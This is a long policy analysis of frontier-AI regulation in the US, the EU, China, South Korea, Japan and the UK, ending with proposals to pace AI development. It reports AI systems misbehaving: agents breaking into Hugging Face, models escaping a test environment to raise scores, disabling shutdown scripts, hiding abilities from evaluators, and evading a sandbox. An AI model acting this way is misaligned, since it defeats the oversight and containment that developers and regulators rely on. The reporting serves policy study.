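Delay is a harder problem. Zuckerberg's warning about losing even a month to Chinese competitors applies here. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei complains that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume it will probably fail. An AI regulator could develop the same habits, since the public would blame it for a disaster but hardly notice a benefit that arrived late. Delays would also hold up defenders, who use models like Fable 5 to repair software.

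Reviewers could save time by starting during training, as Zuckerberg's own proposal for sharing checkpoints allows, and Google's idea of reviewing only significantly more capable models would exempt routine updates. Legislators could also set a deadline, but they would have to decide what happens if it passes before the tests are finished. Allowing automatic release would let a government defeat the law by understaffing the agency, while blocking release until the tests are done would make the developer wait for a slow agency.

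Some critics suspect that licensing benefits the companies asking for it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the June proposal would prompt accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending tests partly address this concern because they exempt small companies entirely. A company that grew past those thresholds would still have to pay for evaluators, security and lawyers all at once, years after its larger rivals had done so. This is unlikely to be decisive for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research. The larger advantage may come from access to officials, if companies that know the testers get decisions sooner. The rule that equally capable models must receive equal treatment would be hard to enforce against that kind of favoritism.

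### Harm before release, and models nobody can recall

A power that applies only at public release cannot prevent harm during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It may also miss the risk from automated research, the fourth in Anthropic's framework, because a model that speeds up AI research is most useful to its own developer, which may never offer it to customers.

The September letter to the Senate therefore called for models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment. Anthropic's risk reports would cover riskier internal models, but the remedies in its framework apply to deployment, and it is unclear whether that includes use by staff. Microsoft's proposed licensing of data centres would apply earlier, at the training stage. A narrower option is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced days after OpenAI's disclosure.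 According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to take emergency action.

An emergency order helps only if somebody knows about the emergency, and in OpenAI's case it would have come after the damage. Approval before internal use would come early enough, but developers make new versions constantly, and requiring an official to approve each one would halt research. A workable rule would probably require approval only for the riskiest steps, such as giving a model with strong hacking skills any route to the internet.

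Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because no government can reverse their release. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the June letter would have achieved little. Users can also strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves, so an evaluator should judge an open-weight model as if it had none. Anthropic's fourth ground for action would need different wording for open-weight models, because it credits a developer for working safeguards.

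That would make open release much harder than closed release for the most capable models. Defenders of open release have reason to object, because open models let researchers inspect the technology and let companies and governments run it without depending on a supplier. In July 2026, Google joined a statement endorsing open-weight models, and Microsoft acknowledges an unresolved tension between openness and security. The June ban strengthened the case for openness abroad. Froman points out that foreign users now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly less advanced.

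An American veto cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, and a foreign model with the same dangerous ability may appear some months after the US government blocks an American one. The delay is still valuable for software security if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities, as the partners in Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview. It is less valuable for biology, where defences take longer to put in place.

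## The European Union: a law completed by codes and standards

The European Union already has the enforcement power over AI companies that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. In an extreme case it can order the model off the market. But the Act contains little detail about how a developer should test a model or what counts as safe enough. Most of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice and in technical standards that have arrived late.

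### Why the legislature left the details to others

European product law has worked this way since the 1980s. For example, the legislature requires that toys not injure children, and specialists in standards bodies then work out how small a loose part may be and how to test it. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the authorities presume that the toy complies. This arrangement leaves the political decision to legislators and lets engineers revise a test without a vote in parliament.

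The AI Act, passed in 2024, applied this method to AI. Policymakers added general-purpose models late, after the launch of ChatGPT (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act made the duties binding but let companies use a code to show that they meet them.

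That was a reasonable choice for a young field. There was no agreed test for whether a model might escape its developer's control, so a standards body would have had little to write down. A group of experts could draft a code within a year and revise it as research improved.

### What a model developer must do

For a general-purpose model, the Act works in four steps:

1. The developer works out whether its model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes so if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.
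2. Under Article 53, the developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.
3. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on.
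4. The developer shows that it has met these duties, either by following the code or by other means that the Commission finds adequate. If a harmonised standard for models appears, following it will create a presumption of compliance.

There is no revenue test, so a rich laboratory that sells very little would still be subject to the full duties once it offered a model in the EU. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as systemic, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. This partly solves the problem of distilled models, but only if somebody notices them.

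Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, but the Commission's AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), examine a model (Article 92) and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if the model is safe.

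Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to open proceedings, let the company see the file and consider its written reply to the preliminary findings. These protections were missing when Washington suspended Anthropic's models in June. They are set out in an implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

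### The code of practice

Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code, with roughly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the code was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July. Developers then had about three weeks before their duties under the Act began.

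The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with systemic-risk models and corresponds to Article 55.

A company that follows the safety chapter begins by writing a safety framework. For every new model, it must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights. It then tests the model, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators, and may continue developing, selling or using it only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office a report with the results and its reasoning.

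The promise to stop resembles the one companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the developer still decides what is acceptable. But an official now reads the developer's reasoning, and a binding duty backs the promise. The public may learn less than it does in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

Following the code also gives weaker protection than following a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission has found the code adequate for showing compliance and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But under the code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act.

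### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. The company said it supported AI safety but, according to TechInformed, criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". Its complaint was mainly about copyright.

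Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The code does go beyond the wording of Article 55 by mentioning outside evaluators, but Article 55 is so general that any useful guidance would have to add to it. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act. TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the original list of signatories, and the current list includes none of the leading Chinese developers.

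A company that doesn't sign the code has to explain to the AI Office its own method of complying with the law, and can expect more questions. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published when the first signatures appeared, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The code is less voluntary than the White House accord, because a company that declines the accord doesn't have to explain itself to anyone, but "forcing" is too strong a word.

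### Harmonised standards for high-risk uses

The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or helping the police. These rules apply to the finished system, whichever model it contains. For these uses, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, the software must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, suitable training data and effective human oversight. A harmonised standard would specify how to measure accuracy and what records to keep. If the company follows it, the authorities must presume that the software meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Without a standard, the company has to decide what "appropriate" means and may have to defend that decision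 years later.

In most cases the company checks its own compliance, with or without a standard. But the makers of some biometric systems can do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or similar official specifications. Otherwise they must pay an outside body to do it.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the AI standards by April 2025, but they missed that date. The subject was new, the committees work by consensus, and they had to deal with fundamental rights, which are much harder to turn into a test than physical properties such as strength. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* that businesses were worried about the lack of standards and guidelines as the planned start of the high-risk rules in August 2026 approached.

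Most member states were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for enforcement, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no pause or grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

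The original proposal would have started the high-risk rules some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It also set a final date in case they were never ready. Parliament and the member states replaced this arrangement with fixed dates. They agreed on 7 May 2026, and the last formal vote was on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

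| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce them | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
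| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they removed the link between the rules and the standards. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same problem in December 2027, and lawmakers will face the same pressure to postpone.

The package also moved AI in machinery to that industry's own safety rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk. The AI Office gained a larger role, chiefly over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the result is neither a suspension nor a "wholesale deregulation", which is fair for the Act as a whole. But almost nothing changed for frontier developers. HaystackID says their duties and deadlines stayed the same, including the August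 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Before August 2026, officials who wanted to examine a new model had to wait for its developer to offer access. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, while cooperation with Anthropic proved more difficult, according to The Decoder. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

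The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying in another way.

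The Commission asked more than thirty companies to explain how they follow the copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these developers had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can repeat it under threat of a fine.

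The summer's break-ins gave the Office its first difficult case. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. By 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

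On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests because the Office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats that account and adds that lawyers doubt whether the Act applies at all.

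Their doubt rests on an exemption in Article 2 for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The argument is serious when applied to OpenAI's unreleased model. It seems weaker for the other model in the same test if it was already on sale in Europe, because the developer of a marketed model has to keep assessing and reducing its risks. The code, which both companies signed, covers development and internal use more clearly. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, so the code cannot fill any gap a court finds in the law.

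By late November the Commission had sent both companies more questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced a fine or ordered any model off the market.

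Signing the code has not protected companies from questions, since the two under the closest public scrutiny are both full signatories. Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive the August safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Companies also received the copyright questions because of what they had failed to publish or answer. This suggests that cooperation matters more to the Office than a signature. However, the Office does not publish its requests, and Meta has not said whether it received one.

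The Commission's pace is harder to defend. In June, the US government shut down two models in one evening without giving its reasons. The Commission has been much more careful, but four months after the break-ins became known, it was still asking how many there had been.

### Complaints from industry and governments

Bertuzzi reports that technology companies complain that the Act slows innovation and makes them hire lawyers instead of engineers. Some advanced models may also reach Europe a few weeks later than other markets. Several governments have partly agreed with the companies. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing in June 2025 and asked for a pause, and Czech and Polish politicians were open to a delay.

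The complaint that the law is vague is strong for high-risk uses, where companies faced a deadline without the standards meant to explain the rules. It is weaker for frontier models, because developers have had a detailed code since 2025 and most of the leading Western developers signed it.

The AI Act's rules differ in how they affect European competitiveness. The duties for systemic-risk models fall mainly on American companies, so they cannot explain why Europe has so few frontier developers. European manufacturers, banks and small software companies, however, will have to spend time and money complying with the high-risk rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports Virkkunen's reply that good regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. That may prove true, but the Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules suggests that it took the complaint about costs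 seriously.

American pressure is a separate difficulty. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might react the same way to enforcement of the AI Act.

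### Complaints from civil society

Campaigners think the EU has conceded too much. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules by sixteen months, so people rejected for a job or loan by an AI system will wait longer for protection. The Commission had already withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

They also object to industry's influence over the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while other participants had far less access. The drafters also removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must examine. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology fears that enforcement will neglect it too. She told Bertuzzi that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" or concentrate only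 on cyberattacks and loss of control.

Other groups want the Office to concentrate on those dangers. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI says the Office should focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computing power a developer used and how its tests turned out. They also ask the Commission to follow its questions with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and withdrawals.

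The Commission says it prefers a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and it may have too few staff to do much else. An official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises them. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which would bring the two teams to about 110 people if all the new staff joined them, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

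## China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom: other national designs

China's government, unlike the European Commission, vets public AI services before launch, but mostly for different dangers than those that concern the Commission. South Korea has put safety duties for frontier developers into law but postponed the fines. Japan's AI law has no fines, and the United Kingdom has an experienced government testing team but no frontier AI law.

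### China: vetting a service before the public can use it

China has no single AI law. *China AI Note* (Duan, 2026) lists at least six binding laws and regulations that bear on AI, from the Cybersecurity Law to rules on recommendation algorithms. The most important for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not models that a company only develops or uses internally. The main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

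A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every public chatbot, must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. In 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out how a company should prepare:

1. It samples its training data and drops any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which include subverting state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers.
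3. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It checks that the model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.
5. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides.

Officially this is a filing, but a company cannot lawfully launch without it, so it works much like a licence. Hundreds of services have passed. The test mostly covers the content a model produces, so a model that can carry out a cyberattack could easily pass. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, found the same emphasis on current harms in China's first national AI security standards, released in 2025.

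Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. People who post such content must declare it, according to the law firm Linklaters. The CAC enforces these rules partly through campaigns, and said the first phase of one in 2025 had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Labelling and new sector-specific rules also drove enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). One new set of rules, on AI companions, took effect in July.

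An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added the law's first article on AI, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). The new article commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it creates no new obligations for developers. Caixin Global (2025) saw the amendment as a turn away from a comprehensive AI law, which had stalled. A senior foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, so a comprehensive law may still be possible.

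### What Framework 3.0 adds on loss of control

China's fullest official treatment of catastrophic risk is in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and has revised it every September since. The 2024 version already acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

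The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats these dangers as partly present. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last example matches what OpenAI's models did in July, though the framework names no company. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might lose control of its speed and direction. It calls for human control of AI at all times and shared international norms on catastrophic risk, but makes AI development the first priority.

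Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't compulsory, but that regulators can use it to assess companies. TC260's members also write the national standards, so a recommendation may later become a condition of registration. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) made a similar point about the framework's previous version.

Companies are meant to assess themselves, outside bodies to verify the results, and regulators to make spot checks, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an official at a CAC technical centre said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still urgently needed.

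Chinese state bodies appear to have started measuring frontier risks late. A benchmark from a government-backed research institute had categories such as "appeal for power", but a May 2025 update reported results only for hallucination, the generation of false information (ChinAI, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*). The institute has since extended the benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. However, a separate state-led benchmark announced in July 2026 was again aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

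### Direction without a written rule

The Chinese state can also steer companies without publishing a rule. Officials summon executives for talks, tell companies what to buy, and control permissions and funding that companies need. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, although no published regulation banned it.

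An AI developer would probably obey a similar instruction to hold back a model, so Beijing could act as fast as Washington did against Anthropic in June. Both approaches share a weakness, because outsiders can't see the government's reasons and a company has little chance of challenging them in court.

Chinese officials have the power to direct companies, but they will not necessarily use it to make them publish safety frameworks. Chinese developers signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, yet by late 2025 none had fulfilled them, and DeepSeek stayed out of the second round of a domestic pledge (AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Beijing could surely have obtained published frameworks if it had cared much about them.

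Some Chinese experts ask why the United States leads the conversation on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. China does regulate far more of what AI companies offer the public. But a developer in California has more specific written duties on catastrophic risk than one in Beijing.

### South Korea: duties now, fines later

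South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen divides it into three tracks: transparency for generative AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields such as health care. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both the safety and the high-impact rules.

Under Article 32, the developer of a frontier model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry's draft safety notice set the threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as California's, and added criteria based on risk, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It also set reporting deadlines. The extra criteria should exclude harmless models, but applying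 them requires the ministry's judgement. In January, officials said that no existing model qualified; if that is still their view, no developer is currently subject to the safety duties.

South Korea's penalties are small. The ministry normally orders a company to correct a violation before fining it, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*). A company can be fined for disobeying such an order, refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a local representative (Cooley, 2026). A developer can therefore be punished for poor safety work only if the ministry notices it and the developer ignores an order to fix it.

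In December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). According to the US International Trade Administration, it will generally not investigate anyone or impose these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The pause will last until at least January 2027.

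A critique published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says South Korea's AI law sounds strict but has little force. It quotes the ministry as seeking an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium" and notes that the government renamed the law's supervisory committee to emphasize strategy. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". Kim Kyeong-man, a senior ministry official, said the law had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", according to a Korea Herald report cited by CoinGeek.

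A grace period makes sense for the start-ups, many of which were unprepared for the transparency rules. It is harder to justify for Article 32, which would affect only a few very rich companies that already do similar work for California and the EU.

### Japan: cooperation and embarrassment

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage research and use, and the government says it wants Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister to prepare a national AI plan.

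Japan's AI law gives companies one general duty, to cooperate with the government's measures. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance or advice. The law contains no licence requirement, compute threshold, deadline for reporting incidents or fines. While preparing it, officials said they could publicly name companies in malicious cases, but the law doesn't mention this. Following the more detailed guidelines for business is voluntary, as is using the test methods published by Japan's AI Safety Institute.

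Japan and Britain responded differently in January 2026 when Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, was making sexualised images of real people at users' request. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation under a binding law, the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. X restricted the feature that month under pressure from several governments, so nobody can tell whether Japan's request would have worked alone.

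Embarrassment probably works better on a Japanese company that depends on domestic customers and good relations with ministries than on a foreign developer. Other Japanese laws still apply, including the ban on unauthorised computer access, but they address harm after it has happened.

### The United Kingdom: expertise without powers

The British government leaves most AI questions to existing regulators, which apply the law in their own fields. For frontier models it relies on the AI Security Institute, a part of the technology ministry founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and studies whether developers' safeguards hold.

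Developers give the UK institute early access to their models by agreement. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only main developer that had allowed tests before release. By the end of the year, the institute and its American counterpart had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute can't require a developer to provide a model, delay a launch or fine a company, and it doesn't certify that a model is safe.

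Open-weight models are a partial exception, because the institute can test them without anyone's permission. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around its sandbox while the institute was testing it in August 2026. But the institute can't download such a model before it is available to everyone else.

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that November that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence. Ministers delayed the bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and again that summer, when they were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright. They have still not introduced one.

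The delay is partly reasonable, because most frontier developers are American and a country with no power over where they train their models has reason to protect the access they give it voluntarily. But a modest law would threaten that access less than ministers seem to fear, since the leading companies have already accepted more demanding duties in the EU. Without a law, the institute has the least leverage over a developer that has decided to stop cooperating, which is the developer it most needs to examine.

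### The four designs compared

| | China | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public generative AI services | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP that meet further criteria; high-impact and generative AI | All AI, in general terms | No frontier law; existing law by sector |
| Testing before release | Compulsory, mainly of content | Developer assesses risks itself | Voluntary | By agreement with the AI Security Institute |
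| Incident reporting | General cybersecurity rules, often within four hours | Part of the safety duties | No AI-specific duty | No AI-specific duty |
| Penalties | Suspension of the service; fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | Up to 30 million won, currently on hold | None; possible public naming | None specific to frontier AI |
| Enforcer | CAC, with other ministries | Ministry of Science and ICT | Cabinet Office, by advice | Existing regulators |
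| Stated aim | Development first, with AI under human control | Growth with minimum regulation | Easiest country for AI | Growth and national security |

South Korea's safety duties are close to those in the EU's Article 55, but its maximum fine is a tiny fraction of the EU's. The British institute works much like CAISI in Washington. Japan, like the White House accord, relies on companies' concern for their reputations. China's registration has no equivalent in force in the United States or Europe. The closest proposal is Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan, which would have examined a model's dangerous abilities instead of its political answers.

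None of the four countries' rules would clearly have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. China's cybersecurity rules put the duty to report mainly on whoever runs the damaged network, which in that case was the victim. South Korea's rules might have applied if the ministry had decided that the models met its criteria.

These governments also mean different things by "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and in Chinese rules it extends to political content. Framework 3.0 also lists among its risks the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off chips and software. American officials defend those controls as protection against dangerous Chinese AI.

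Britain has narrowed what it means by AI safety. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Japan's AI law mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, all of which can occur without a frontier model. South Korea's act covers both rejected loan applications and models that escape their developer's control, under separate articles.

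The differences matter most when governments promise to share information about incidents. A Chinese official might reasonably report a wave of political deepfakes through the new channel with Washington and leave out a contained escape during a test, while an American official might do the reverse. Framework 3.0 gives the two sides a starting point, since in it Chinese experts now describe the kind of escape that alarmed Americans in July.

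## The case for an internationally agreed slowdown

A power to block releases does little about a model that a company keeps in-house and uses to build the next one. Some researchers and developers call this recursive self-improvement and consider it the riskiest use of a model. If each model speeds up work on the next, a company could go within months from a model its staff can control to one they cannot. People who worry about this favour pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing the development of more capable AI, ideally in several countries at once.

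AI has at least begun to do some of the work of AI research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its code, and it became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Writing code is only part of research, so Claude's share of the whole was smaller than that. But people who chose a milder remedy are now worried too. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They thought that probably nothing else could prevent a catastrophe.

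### Preparing to slow down, slowing down and stopping

Some people who talk about slowing AI want governments to build the means to slow development later if they need to. Others want a slowdown only if a condition is met, such as a model reaching a certain ability or a rival country agreeing to join. A smaller group wants development to halt now.

*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) was the largest call to build the means for a slowdown. In it, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that they did not want a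 pause, only the option of one.

The statement eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*.

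The employees who signed the statement see unreleased models every day, so their concern is good evidence that progress is speeding up, but weaker evidence that their employers would give anything up. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but so far they haven't had to give up anything by doing so.

In September, Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. His two reasons were AI's growing role in building AI since the summer and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers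 to learn much about the danger from them. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
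2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
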